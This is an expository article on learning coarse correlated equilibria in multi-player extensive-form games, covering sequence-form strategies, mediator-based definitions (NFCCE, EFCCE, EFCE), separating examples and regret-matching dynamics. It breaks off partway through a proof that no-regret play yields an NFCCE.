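# Learning Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Extensive-Form Games

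## Tree-form games, mediators and regret

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' strategies from which no player gains by opting out before learning which strategy the distribution has picked for them. Moulin and Vial (1978) introduced the idea in *Strategically zero-sum games* for games in which all players move once, at the same time. In poker, haggling and auctions with several rounds, players move in turn and learn only some of the relevant information as they play. Theorists model these as extensive-form games, which are played on a tree. Interest in the coarse correlated equilibria of these games comes largely from learning. If every player keeps adjusting their strategy to past results by a suitable rule, without knowing the others' payoffs, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of such equilibria. How many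 repetitions this takes, and which version of the concept the players reach, depends on the tree, the number of players and the rule.

### Trees, chance and hidden information

A game tree branches from a root to leaves, each with one payoff per player. Every other node belongs either to a player, who chooses a branch, or to chance, where a fixed probability distribution determines the branch, as in a die roll or a deal of cards. Hidden information is represented by information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. All nodes in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the moves available.

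In a small two-player game, Player 1 first chooses Out, which ends the game, or In. After In, a fair coin is flipped. Player 2 sees the coin and chooses Left or Right. Player 1, who has seen neither the coin nor Player 2's choice, then picks Up or Down, and the game ends. The tree has nine leaves, one after Out and eight after In. Player 1 has two information sets. One contains only the root, and the other contains the four nodes where Player 1 picks Up or Down, one for each combination of coin and Player 2's choice. Player 2 also has two information sets, one for heads and one for tails.

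*Efficient Decentralized Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Coarse Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and Sandholm, 2021) assumes perfect recall, as most of this literature does. Perfect recall means that no player forgets what they once knew or did, so all nodes in an information set share the same history of the player's own moves. Player 1's four later nodes meet this condition because each follows In. A bridge partnership modelled as a single player lacks perfect recall, because that player knows one hand when bidding from one chair and no longer knows it when bidding from the other.

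### Plans and sequences

A full set of instructions for player 1 would name an action at both information sets, which makes four combinations, but Out with Up and Out with Down never differ in play. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, therefore use reduced plans, which choose an action only at information sets that the player's own earlier choices leave reachable. From here on, "plan" means a reduced plan. Player 1 has three plans: Out, In–Up and In–Down. Player 2 still has four, because the coin can land on either side whatever player 2 intends, so each plan must cover both.

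The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of parallel information sets like player 2's. If the coin is replaced with a $k$-sided die whose roll player 2 sees, player 2 has $k$ information sets, all reachable, with two actions at each, and therefore $2^k$ plans. The tree grows only linearly, by four leaves for each extra side.

| Sides of the die ($k$) | Leaves of the tree ($4k+1$) | Player 2's plans ($2^k$) | Player 2's sequences ($2k+1$) |
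|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 41 | 1,024 | 21 |
| 30 | 121 | 1,073,741,824 | 61 |

Textbooks analyse a one-shot game by listing it as a table with one row or column per strategy. Any tree game has such a table, with plans as the strategies, but a table with 30 sides is impractical to write down. Adding players makes the table larger because it needs a cell for every combination of plans. Three players with ten parallel two-action information sets each already produce $2^{30}$ cells.

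The last column of the table counts the objects that rescue the analysis. A sequence is the string of a player's own moves from the root down to some action; the empty sequence, $\varnothing$, stands for having made no move yet. Player 1 has five sequences: $\varnothing$, Out, In, In–Up and In–Down. A strategy in sequence form gives each sequence a number $q$, the product of the probabilities with which the player makes the moves in it. Two kinds of linear constraint define the valid vectors:

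$$q(\varnothing)=1,\qquad q(\sigma(I))=\sum_{a\in A(I)} q(I,a)\quad\text{for every information set } I,$$

where $\sigma(I)$ is the player's last sequence before reaching $I$ and $A(I)$ is the set of actions there. For player 1 they come to $q(\text{Out})+q(\text{In})=1$ and $q(\text{In–Up})+q(\text{In–Down})=q(\text{In})$.

Suppose player 1 draws a plan at random before the game, choosing Out with probability 1/2, In–Up with 1/3 and In–Down with 1/6. The sequence form of this mixture is $q(\text{Out})=q(\text{In})=1/2$, $q(\text{In–Up})=1/3$ and $q(\text{In–Down})=1/6$. Player 1 could get the same effect by randomising at each move, playing In with probability 1/2 and then Up with probability $(1/3)/(1/2)=2/3$. Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall any mixture of plans can be converted into a strategy that randomises move by move. Von Stengel showed in 1996 that the sequence form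 is as expressive as these move-by-move strategies, as *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) notes.

When players randomise independently, the probability of reaching a leaf is the chance probability on the path times one $q$ for each player, so the expected payoff is linear in each player's own vector. This relies on independence, because one vector per player doesn't record how the players' choices are correlated, and a correlated equilibrium depends on that correlation.

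### Why Nash equilibrium is a hard target

In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept, players randomise independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. When two players have exactly opposed interests, they can compute an equilibrium efficiently, and simple learning rules lead to one. With more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, two problems arise.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes PPAD roughly as the class of search problems whose solutions exist for the same combinatorial reason that every game has a Nash equilibrium. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. The term "NP-complete" doesn't apply because NP consists of yes-or-no questions,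 and the answer to whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is always yes. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved completeness for four players, two further proofs established it for three, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proved it for two.

Approximate Nash equilibria are also hard to compute. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that for two players with $n$ actions each, the problem stays PPAD-complete even if each player may still gain up to $1/\text{poly}(n)$ by deviating. If the permitted gain is a small constant, an algorithm with running time $n^{O(\log n)}$ exists, and *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that nothing much faster is possible under a standard kind of hardness assumption. With many players, the problem is PPAD-complete even for a constant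 error. These hardness results also apply to tree games, since a one-shot game is a special case of a tree game.

The other problem is that a game can have several Nash equilibria. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) studies the following game. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
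|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria, worth 4, 14/3 and 56/23 to each player. If player 1 plays its strategy from the equilibrium worth 4 (Middle) and player 2 plays its strategy from the one worth 14/3 (Left with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3), player 1 averages 1 and player 2 gets nothing.

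### The mediator

Aumann's remedy was a shared random signal, which later writers usually describe as a mediator. This imagined device draws one strategy per player from a joint distribution known to everyone, then tells each player only their own strategy, as a recommendation it cannot enforce. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow their recommendation after hearing it, provided the others follow theirs.

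Suppose the mediator in the game above draws Top–Left, Top–Right or Bottom–Left with probability 1/3 each. If player 1 hears "Bottom", player 2 must have heard "Left", so player 1's payoff is 7 for Bottom, 6 for Top and 0 for Middle. If player 1 hears "Top", player 2 is equally likely to have heard "Left" or "Right", so player 1's expected payoff is 4 for Top, 3.5 for Bottom and 1.5 for Middle. Player 1 does best by obeying in both cases, and by symmetry so does player 2. Each player's expected payoff is 5, which is higher than in any Nash equilibrium of this game.

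Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a fifty-year retrospective that borrows Aumann's title, write the condition as a list of linear inequalities. A distribution $p$ over action profiles is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ 0,$$

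where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff.

Moulin and Vial's version changes the moment of choice. Each player decides whether to accept the device before hearing anything. Whoever accepts is bound to the recommendation, and whoever declines picks an action unaided. Only one inequality per alternative remains:

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(a)\ \ge\ \sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } b_i.$$

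Adding up Aumann's inequalities over all recommendations $a_i$ yields this one, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. The converse fails, as a game of Moulin and Vial's shows:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

If the device picks each of the three diagonal cells with probability 1/3, a player who accepts expects $(3+7+2)/3=4$. If player 1 declines while player 2 accepts, Top and Middle each give player 1 an expected payoff of 8/3 and Bottom gives 1, so accepting is better. The same calculation for player 2 gives the same result. But if player 1 heard "Bottom" before deciding whether to accept, player 1 would know that player 2 is about to play Right, and would switch to Top for 4 instead of 2. The only correlated equilibrium of this game is Top–Left, which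 gives each player 3.

The example also shows a weakness of coarse correlated equilibria, which can include moves that no player would knowingly choose. Top gives player 1 a higher payoff than Bottom against every column, yet the device has player 1 play Bottom a third of the time. Forges and Ray note that coarse correlated and correlated equilibria coincide when every player has just two actions, but a player with even two decision points in a tree usually has more than two plans.

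Both lists of inequalities are linear in $p$, so the solutions form a convex set, and a linear program finds one quickly when the game is given as a table. Nash equilibrium also requires $p$ to be a product of independent strategies, which breaks convexity. For a tree, where plans replace actions, the linear program has exponentially many variables. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, proved that computing even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard when players choose from general polytopes (regions bounded by linear inequalities). Whether the same holds for game trees is an open problem. They also proved that a learner on a tree may need exponentially many rounds to meet the no-regret condition that corresponds to Aumann's notion, if the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the size of the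 strategy space. Ordinary regret minimisation still reaches coarse correlated equilibrium, even in games with exponentially many strategies.

In a tree-form game, players can be offered the chance to opt out either once, before play starts, or at each decision point. The first timing defines the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), and the second defines the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE). Neither requires an actual mediator. When players learn by repeated play, the joint distribution is the record of what they played, and the mediator is a convenient way to state the condition on that record.

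### External regret

External regret compares what a player earned over $T$ rounds with what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same moves by everyone else:

$$R_i^T=\max_{\hat x}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i^t(\hat x)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i^t(x_i^t).$$

Here $x_i^t$ is the strategy that player $i$ used in round $t$, and $u_i^t(x)$ is the payoff that strategy $x$ would have brought in that round, given what the others did. As an example, let two players each show one side of a coin, and let our player earn 1 for showing the same side as the opponent and 0 otherwise. Four rounds might go like this:

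| Round | Opponent | Player | Payoff | Running regret for heads | Running regret for tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | tails | heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | heads | tails | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | heads | heads | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The player earned 1 in total. Playing heads every round would have earned 3 and playing tails every round 1, so the external regret is $3-1=2$, or half a point per round. Matching the opponent every round would have earned 4, but that requires switching sides between rounds, so it is not a fixed strategy. External regret also holds the opponent's moves constant, although a real opponent might well have reacted to a player who always showed heads.

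A learning rule has no regret if $R_i^T/T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the other players do. Hannan proved in 1957 that such rules exist. The simplest is regret matching, from Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*: choose each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, and ignore actions whose regret is negative. With $R^t(k)$ for the running regret of action $k$ after round $t$, and $[x]^+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, the update is

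$$p^{t+1}(k)=\frac{[R^t(k)]^+}{\sum_{j}[R^t(j)]^+},$$

and when no regret is positive the player may choose in any way, usually uniformly. (The headline rule of the paper is a different one. It measures regret relative to the last action played, tends to stick with that action, and leads to Aumann's correlated equilibrium when everyone uses it.)

The player in the coin game was following regret matching. In round 1, the player chose heads or tails with equal probability. Only heads had positive regret after that, so the player showed heads with certainty in round 2, and lost. Both regrets were then 1, so the probabilities were equal again in round 3. In round 4, the regrets were 2 for heads and 1 for tails, so heads had probability 2/3. In round 5, the player will show heads with certainty.

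An opponent who knows the rule can win a round like the second, but the player's average regret still vanishes. Let $r_k$ be the regret that the coming round adds for action $k$, and weight each $r_k$ by the positive regret that $k$ already has. These weights are proportional to the player's action probabilities, so the weighted average payoff of the actions equals the player's expected payoff, and the weighted sum of the $r_k$ is zero in expectation. The expected sum of the squared positive regrets therefore grows by at most the sum of the squares of the new terms, which is at most $m\Delta^2$ per round for $m$ actions and payoffs that span a range $\Delta$. After $T$ rounds the expected external regret is at most $\Delta\sqrt{mT}$, or $\Delta\sqrt{m/T}$ per round.

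This argument holds whether the $m$ actions are single moves or whole plans, so a player could in principle run regret matching on the table of a tree game. In *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games*, Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) point out that the number of plans makes this slow. With $m=2^k$ plans and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after $100\cdot 2^k$ rounds, which is 102,400 for the ten-sided die and about a hundred billion for the thirty-sided one. Other no-regret rules, such as multiplicative weights, have bounds that grow with the logarithm of $m$ and so need far fewer rounds. But a direct implementation of any of them still updates one number per plan. For the thirty-sided die, that means about a billion updates after every round, even though the game's tree has only 121 leaves.

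## The two definitions and a game that separates them

Whether a joint distribution over plans is an equilibrium depends on when a player may abandon their plan, what they know then, and what they lose by doing so. Below, $\mu$ is the joint distribution, $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ is one combination of plans drawn from $\mu$, $\pi_{-i}$ is $\pi$ without player $i$'s plan, and $u_i(\pi)$ is player $i$'s payoff from $\pi$, averaged over chance moves.

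### Opting out before play starts

Under the normal-form notion, NFCCE, each player faces Moulin and Vial's choice once, before the first move, and what they accept or decline is a plan for the whole game. A player who declines plays unaided to the end, against opponents who still follow their plans. The distribution is an NFCCE if nobody expects to gain by declining:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\,[u_i(\pi)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\,[u_i(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i})]\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every plan } \hat\pi_i.$$

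Checking fixed plans is enough, because a player who declines and then randomises gets an average of the payoffs from the fixed plans. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) defines an NFCCE as a coarse correlated equilibrium of the table whose strategies are the reduced plans.

Since that table is usually too large to write down, Farina and colleagues restate the condition in terms of sequences. They use a joint object, the correlation plan $\xi$, because separate strategy vectors for the players would lose the correlation. Its entry $\xi(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)$ is the probability that $\mu$ draws, for every player $j$, a plan containing all the moves in $\sigma_j$. For a leaf $z$, let $\sigma_j(z)$ be player $j$'s sequence on the path to $z$. Let $\xi_i(\sigma;z)$ be the entry with sequence $\sigma$ for player $i$ and $\sigma_j(z)$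 for every other player $j$.

If everyone obeys, the game ends at $z$ with probability $p_0(z)\,\xi_i(\sigma_i(z);z)$, where $p_0(z)$ is the product of the chance probabilities on the path. Now suppose player $i$ declines and uses a sequence-form strategy $y$. The others' plans allow $z$ with probability $\xi_i(\varnothing;z)$, because the empty sequence puts no condition on the plan that player $i$ turned down. Player $i$'s own moves allow $z$ with probability $y(\sigma_i(z))$, independently of the draw. The NFCCE condition becomes

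$$\sum_{z} p_0(z)\,u_i(z)\,\xi_i(\varnothing;z)\,y(\sigma_i(z))\ \le\ \sum_{z} p_0(z)\,u_i(z)\,\xi_i(\sigma_i(z);z)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } y.$$

(Farina and colleagues omit $p_0(z)$, which equals 1 in games without chance moves.)

The full correlation plan can still be large. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) gives a game in which $n$ players move one after another, with two actions each, and $3^n$ combinations of sequences are compatible. But for each leaf, the inequality uses only one entry for obedience and one for each player who might decline.

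### Opting out during play

Farina and colleagues introduced the extensive-form notion, EFCCE, in the same paper. The mediator again draws complete plans before the game, but reveals them one move at a time, as each player reaches the relevant information set. The player must decide whether to commit to the recommended move before seeing it, knowing $\mu$, what they have observed in the game and which moves the mediator has recommended to them so far. Accepting binds the player for that move only. If the player refuses, the mediator withholds that recommendation and all later ones.

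The definition of an EFCCE uses an imagined deviator called a trigger agent. A trigger agent for player $i$ has an information set $\hat I$ and a continuation $\hat\pi$, which fixes the moves at $\hat I$ and at the later information sets those moves leave reachable. The agent follows every recommendation unless and until the game reaches $\hat I$, then ignores them and plays $\hat\pi$ to the end. A distribution is an EFCCE if no trigger agent has a higher expected payoff than a player who follows every recommendation.

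Write $\pi_i[\hat I\to\hat\pi]$ for the plan $\pi_i$ with its moves from $\hat I$ onwards replaced by $\hat\pi$, and leave $\pi_i$ as it is if it does not allow $\hat I$ to be reached. Then $\mu$ is an EFCCE if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\,[u_i(\pi)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\,\bigl[u_i(\pi_i[\hat I\to\hat\pi],\,\pi_{-i})\bigr]\quad\text{for every } i,\ \hat I \text{ and } \hat\pi.$$

In an $\varepsilon$-approximate EFCCE, the right-hand side may exceed the left by at most $\varepsilon$.

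In sequence form, only the leaves below $\hat I$ matter, since the agent reaches all other leaves exactly as often as an obedient player does. With $Z_{\hat I}$ for the leaves below $\hat I$ and $\sigma(\hat I)$ for the player's last sequence before it, the condition is

$$\sum_{z\in Z_{\hat I}} p_0(z)\,u_i(z)\,\xi_i(\sigma(\hat I);z)\,y(\sigma_i(z))\ \le\ \sum_{z\in Z_{\hat I}} p_0(z)\,u_i(z)\,\xi_i(\sigma_i(z);z)$$

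for every $i$, every $\hat I$ and every strategy $y$ with $y(\sigma(\hat I))=1$. That last requirement reflects the fact that the agent has already arrived at $\hat I$ when $y$ takes over.

The left-hand side now has $\xi_i(\sigma(\hat I);z)$ in place of $\xi_i(\varnothing;z)$. A player who declines at the start faces the others' plans averaged over all draws, whereas a trigger agent faces them averaged over only the draws in which player $i$'s recommendations lead towards $\hat I$. By obeying until $\hat I$, the agent has benefited from the mediator's coordination and may have learned something about the others' plans, and both can make a late exit more profitable than an early one.

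### The game

Two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. If the choices differ, the game ends and both get 0. If they match, player 1 then chooses c, which gives 4 to each player, or d, which gives 3 to player 1 and 7 to player 2. Player 1 remembers their first choice, so a match on A and a match on B lead to separate information sets. Player 1 therefore has three information sets and four plans, and player 2 has one information set and two plans.

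| Player 1's plan | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A–c** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A–d** | 3, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **B–c** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| **B–d** | 0, 0 | 3, 7 |

The mediator flips a fair coin. On heads it draws A–d for player 1 and A for player 2, and on tails it draws B–d for player 1 and B for player 2. The players always match, and player 1 always hears d afterwards.

Player 1 gets 3 by obeying. If player 1 declines at the start, they have to guess player 2's move. The best guess is right half the time and earns 4 when it is, so declining earns at most 2. Player 2 gets 7 by obeying and 3.5 by declining. Neither player gains by declining before play, so the distribution is an NFCCE.

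The mediator's coin flip removes player 1's incentive to decline the plan. If the mediator drew the match on A with probability $q$, declining would be worth $4\max(q,1-q)$ to player 1, so the arrangement is an NFCCE only for $q$ between 1/4 and 3/4. If the match were always on A, player 1 could decline, play A–c and collect 4.

Player 1 can instead wait before deviating. A trigger agent whose designated information set is the match on A follows the mediator's first recommendation. If the players match on A, it then plays c whatever the mediator recommends and gets 4 instead of 3. If they match on B, it keeps obeying and still gets 3. In the sequence-form inequality, $\xi_1(\text{A};z)$ is 1/2 for both leaves below the match on A, so the left-hand side is $4\cdot\tfrac12=2$ and the right-hand side is $3\cdot\tfrac12=1.5$. The inequality fails, so the distribution is not an EFCCE.

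The violation is 1/2 when the agent's gain is averaged over the whole game, because the match on A happens half the time. It is 1 under the definition of Cheval and colleagues, which uses payoffs conditional on reaching the information set. The two definitions have the same exact equilibria but can have different approximate ones. With gains averaged over the whole game, this distribution is a 1/2-approximate EFCCE, yet a player who switched to c after either match would gain 1 point per game. This player gains more than a trigger agent because a trigger agent deviates at only one information set, and the gains at separate branches add up.

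Under NFCCE, the players can together earn 10, the highest total at any leaf. Under EFCCE, they can earn at most 8. After a match, c always gives player 1 more than d, so an EFCCE can't recommend d at a match that the players reach with positive probability. Every match is then worth 8 in total and every mismatch 0. Always recommending A–c and A reaches the bound of 8.

Player 1 can refuse after the match without losing anything because the mediator has nothing further to offer. Suppose that after c or d both players choose A or B once more, again without seeing each other's choice, and each receives an extra $v$ if they match. The mediator draws this second match by a separate fair coin. A player 1 who refuses after the first match gains 1 by playing c, but then makes the second match only half the time and so loses $v/2$ on average. Once $v$ is 2 or more, player 1 no longer gains by refusing,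 and the mediator can recommend d in an EFCCE.

### Deciding after seeing the move

The extensive-form correlated equilibrium, EFCE, which von Stengel and Forges proposed in 2008, has the same mediator and the same penalty, but the player sees the recommended move before deciding whether to make it. The trigger is now a pair: the agent obeys until it reaches $\hat I$ and hears the particular recommendation $\hat a$ there, and then plays $\hat\pi$. If it hears something else at $\hat I$, it goes on obeying. It suffices to check every player, every such pair and every fixed continuation, as *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) notes. In sequence form, the condition is

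$$\sum_{z\in Z_{\hat I}} p_0(z)\,u_i(z)\,\xi_i((\hat I,\hat a);z)\,y(\sigma_i(z))\ \le\ \sum_{z\in Z_{\hat I,\hat a}} p_0(z)\,u_i(z)\,\xi_i(\sigma_i(z);z),$$

again with $y(\sigma(\hat I))=1$, where $Z_{\hat I,\hat a}$ contains only the leaves that follow $\hat a$. The left-hand sum must cover all leaves below $\hat I$, because the agent may choose a different move from $\hat a$. (The supplement to Farina and colleagues' paper prints the smaller set on both sides, although the proof there uses the larger one.)

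The table sets these concepts beside Aumann's correlated equilibrium applied to whole plans, which the literature calls the normal-form correlated equilibrium, or NFCE.

| Concept | What the player has seen when deciding | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | No recommendation | The whole plan |
| EFCCE | The moves recommended earlier | The recommendation here and all later ones |
| EFCE | The moves recommended earlier and the one here | All later recommendations |
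| NFCE | The whole plan | Nothing, as the player has already read it all |

A player who has seen less can tailor a deviation to fewer cases, so the mediator has fewer deviations to deter. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019) explains that the mediator can get players to make moves that hurt them, as long as obeying is worthwhile on average over what they have not yet seen.

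The inclusions EFCE ⊆ EFCCE ⊆ NFCCE follow from adding up gains. Let $G_i(\hat I,\hat\pi)$ be player $i$'s expected gain from rejecting the recommendation at $\hat I$ before seeing it and playing $\hat\pi$ from there on. Let $G_i(\hat I,\hat a,\hat\pi)$ be the expected gain from switching to $\hat\pi$ at $\hat I$ only when the recommendation is $\hat a$. Both are averages over the whole game, and draws in which the deviation never happens count as zero.

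*Every EFCE is an EFCCE.* A player who refuses unseen refuses whatever the recommendation would have been. The possible recommendations are mutually exclusive, so

$$G_i(\hat I,\hat\pi)=\sum_{\hat a\in A(\hat I)}G_i(\hat I,\hat a,\hat\pi).$$

In an EFCE no term on the right is positive, so the sum is not positive either.

*Every EFCCE is an NFCCE.* Let $\mathcal I_i^0$ be the information sets at which player $i$ moves for the first time. Any run of the game passes through at most one of them, and player $i$'s plan has no influence on which. Declining before play and using the plan $\hat\pi_i$ therefore has the same effect as refusing at whichever of these information sets comes up. The gain from declining is

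$$\sum_{I\in\mathcal I_i^0}G_i(I,\hat\pi_i^{I}),$$

where $\hat\pi_i^{I}$ is the part of $\hat\pi_i$ from $I$ onwards. If the game ends without a move by player $i$, the payoff is the same either way. In an EFCCE no term is positive, so declining does not pay. ∎

The highest total payoff a mediator can arrange therefore stays the same or rises from EFCE to EFCCE to NFCCE, but finding it is NP-hard for all three in games with chance moves or more than two players.

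The agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE) doesn't fit on this chain. In an AFCE, a player may refuse one recommendation after seeing it but still receives and follows the later ones. Celli and colleagues stated that every NFCCE is an AFCE. Cheval and colleagues refute this with a game in which two players each choose d, s or ℓ without seeing the other's choice. If either picks d, both get 2. If both pick s or both pick ℓ, they get nothing. If one picks s and the other ℓ, the player who picked s gets 5 and the other gets 1. If a mediator recommends (s, ℓ) or (ℓ, s) with equal probability, each player expects 3 from following and at most 2.5 from declining before seeing a recommendation, so this is an NFCCE. But a player who is told to play ℓ would get 1 by following and 2 by switching to d, so it is not an AFCE.

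Neither extensive-form condition restricts recommendations at information sets that obedient play never reaches. Both sides of the inequality are zero there, so the mediator can recommend any move, however much it would hurt the player who receives it. The mediator can use such recommendations to threaten other players. In the EFCEs that Farina and colleagues computed for a naval game and a bargaining game, opponents punish a player caught deviating, and some sequences of moves work as passcodes that a deviator gets wrong.

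### The same table without the tree

If player 1 instead chooses c or d at the outset, both players move once, at the same time. Player 1 picks one of (A,c), (A,d), (B,c) and (B,d), and player 2 picks A or B. The payoff table is the same as the one above because c and d affect the payoffs only when the first choices match.

Each player now has a single information set, at the start, so refusing there is the same as declining before play. The EFCCE condition therefore reduces to the NFCCE condition. The mediator's even draw between (A,d) with A and (B,d) with B is now an EFCCE, though it was not one in the tree. It still isn't an EFCE, because a player 1 told to play (A,d) knows that player 2 will play A and gains 1 by switching to (A,c).

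The highest total payoffs under each notion are:

| | NFCCE | EFCCE | EFCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks c or d after the match | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 1 picks c or d at the outset | 10 | 10 | 8 |

NFCCE depends only on the table of payoffs, and duplicate rows don't affect it. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) uses this insensitivity to duplicates to characterise coarse correlated equilibrium. In its example, the top row gives player 1 one point against the left column and nothing against the right, and the bottom row does the reverse. It is a correlated equilibrium for a mediator to always recommend the top row and pick each column with equal probability. If the table also contains an exact copy of the top row, and the mediator recommends the copy only when player 2 is about to play right, player 1 will switch to the bottom row on hearing "copy", so this is no longer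 a correlated equilibrium. It is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who must decide whether to deviate before hearing the recommendation can't use it. Full plans that differ only at unreachable information sets are duplicates of this kind, so working with reduced plans leaves the NFCCE condition unchanged.

EFCCE depends on the tree, which some theorists would count against it. In 1986, Kohlberg and Mertens proposed that refinements of Nash equilibrium should depend only on the reduced table. But the two versions of the game differ in what player 1 can do. In the tree, player 1 makes the second choice after learning that the players have matched, and the table doesn't represent this timing.

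EFCE depends on the tree too, though the totals above do not show it. Cheval and colleagues describe a signalling game from von Stengel and Forges in which a job applicant, strong or weak with equal probability, sends an eager or a generic letter, and the company, seeing only the letter, accepts or rejects. If the mediator reveals whole plans in advance, the company rejects everyone in every equilibrium, and the total payoff is 6. If the mediator reveals moves one at a time, there is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 10. In it, the company accepts only the letter assigned to strong applicants, and the mediator assigns weak applicants a letter at random. A weak applicant who sees only their own assigned letter can't tell which letter the company will accept, but one who had seen the whole plan would know which to send.

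### Which commitment fits which setting

NFCCE needs little communication. Celli and colleagues motivate it with the example of bidders who collude in an auction, where talking during the bidding is illegal. The bidders can arrange a joint draw beforehand, but nobody can send them the messages at each decision that EFCE and EFCCE would require.

However, the ban on talking supports only half of the assumption. In an NFCCE, a player who has accepted must also carry out the plan after reading it and watching the game unfold. No court would hold colluding bidders to it. In the matching game, someone would have to stop player 1 from playing c once the match has happened. Even for one-shot games, *The power of mediators* (2025) describes the mediators behind coarse equilibria as having a "somewhat unnatural power" to make players follow what they have heard, and in an extensive-form game that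 power has to last until play ends. NFCCE better describes players who hand over execution, for instance by giving a sealed bidding program to a third party. NFCE is the fitting concept when messages come only before play and nothing binds the players.

EFCCE requires less commitment but more communication with the mediator. A player commits to one move at a time and can stop at any information set. Farina and colleagues list traffic control, load balancing and carbon abatement as natural settings for mediators who recommend actions without enforcing them. Drivers who receive turn-by-turn directions can read each one before deciding whether to follow it, as in EFCE. EFCCE would fit a driver who hands the next stretch to an automated system before learning which road it will take.

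*Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) describes two ways to deliver such recommendations for EFCE. The mediator can seal them all in envelopes before play, each to be opened only at the right information set, or issue them during play and stop after a deviation. Sealed envelopes need little enforcement under EFCE. A reduced plan contains no moves for information sets that its own choices rule out, so a player who departs from the recommended move finds no further envelopes. Under EFCCE, a player who refuses a recommendation without seeing it may still happen to make the recommended move, in which case the next envelope exists. Someone must then keep the player from opening it, so a mediator who is present during play suits EFCCE better.

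The two coarse notions can differ even when every player moves only once, if players first learn something in private. *The power of mediators* studies such games, in which each player learns a private type, such as what an item is worth to them, and then acts. It defines one coarse notion in which a player deviates with a whole strategy, covering all types, and another in which a single type deviates with a single action. These match the timings of NFCCE and EFCCE, respectively. NFCCE fits firms that join a bidding arrangement before they know their costs. If each firm can still stay out once it knows its costs, EFCCE is the right test, because the arrangement must also satisfy the firms that turn out to have the most to gain by leaving.

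When the distribution comes from learning, the two timings correspond to two ways of measuring regret over the rounds played. Suppose the players of the matching game have alternated for $T$ rounds between A–d with A and B–d with B. Player 1 has earned $3T$, and the best fixed plan would have earned $2T$, so player 1's external regret is $-T$. Playing c after every match would have earned $4T$. Coarse trigger regret includes this missed gain, but external regret does not.

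## Why no-regret self-play leads to the normal-form notion

When the players of the matching game alternated between A–d with A and B–d with B, neither had positive external regret, and their record of play was an NFCCE. The second fact follows from the first, as it would in any finite game, because a player's average regret equals what that player would gain by declining a plan drawn from the record.

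### The theorem

In each round $t$, every player $i$ plays a plan $\pi_i^t$, and $\pi^t$ is the resulting combination. The empirical frequency of play after $T$ rounds gives each combination its share of the rounds:

$$\bar\mu^T(\pi)=\frac{|\{t\le T:\pi^t=\pi\}|}{T}.$$

*Theorem.* If every player's external regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon T$, then $\bar\mu^T$ is an $\varepsilon$-NFCCE.

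*Proof.* Fix a player $i$ and an alternative plan $\hat\pi_i$. External regret is the largest gain from any fixed plan, so the gain from this one is no larger:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^t)-u_i(\pi^t)\bigr]\ \le\ \varepsilon T.$$

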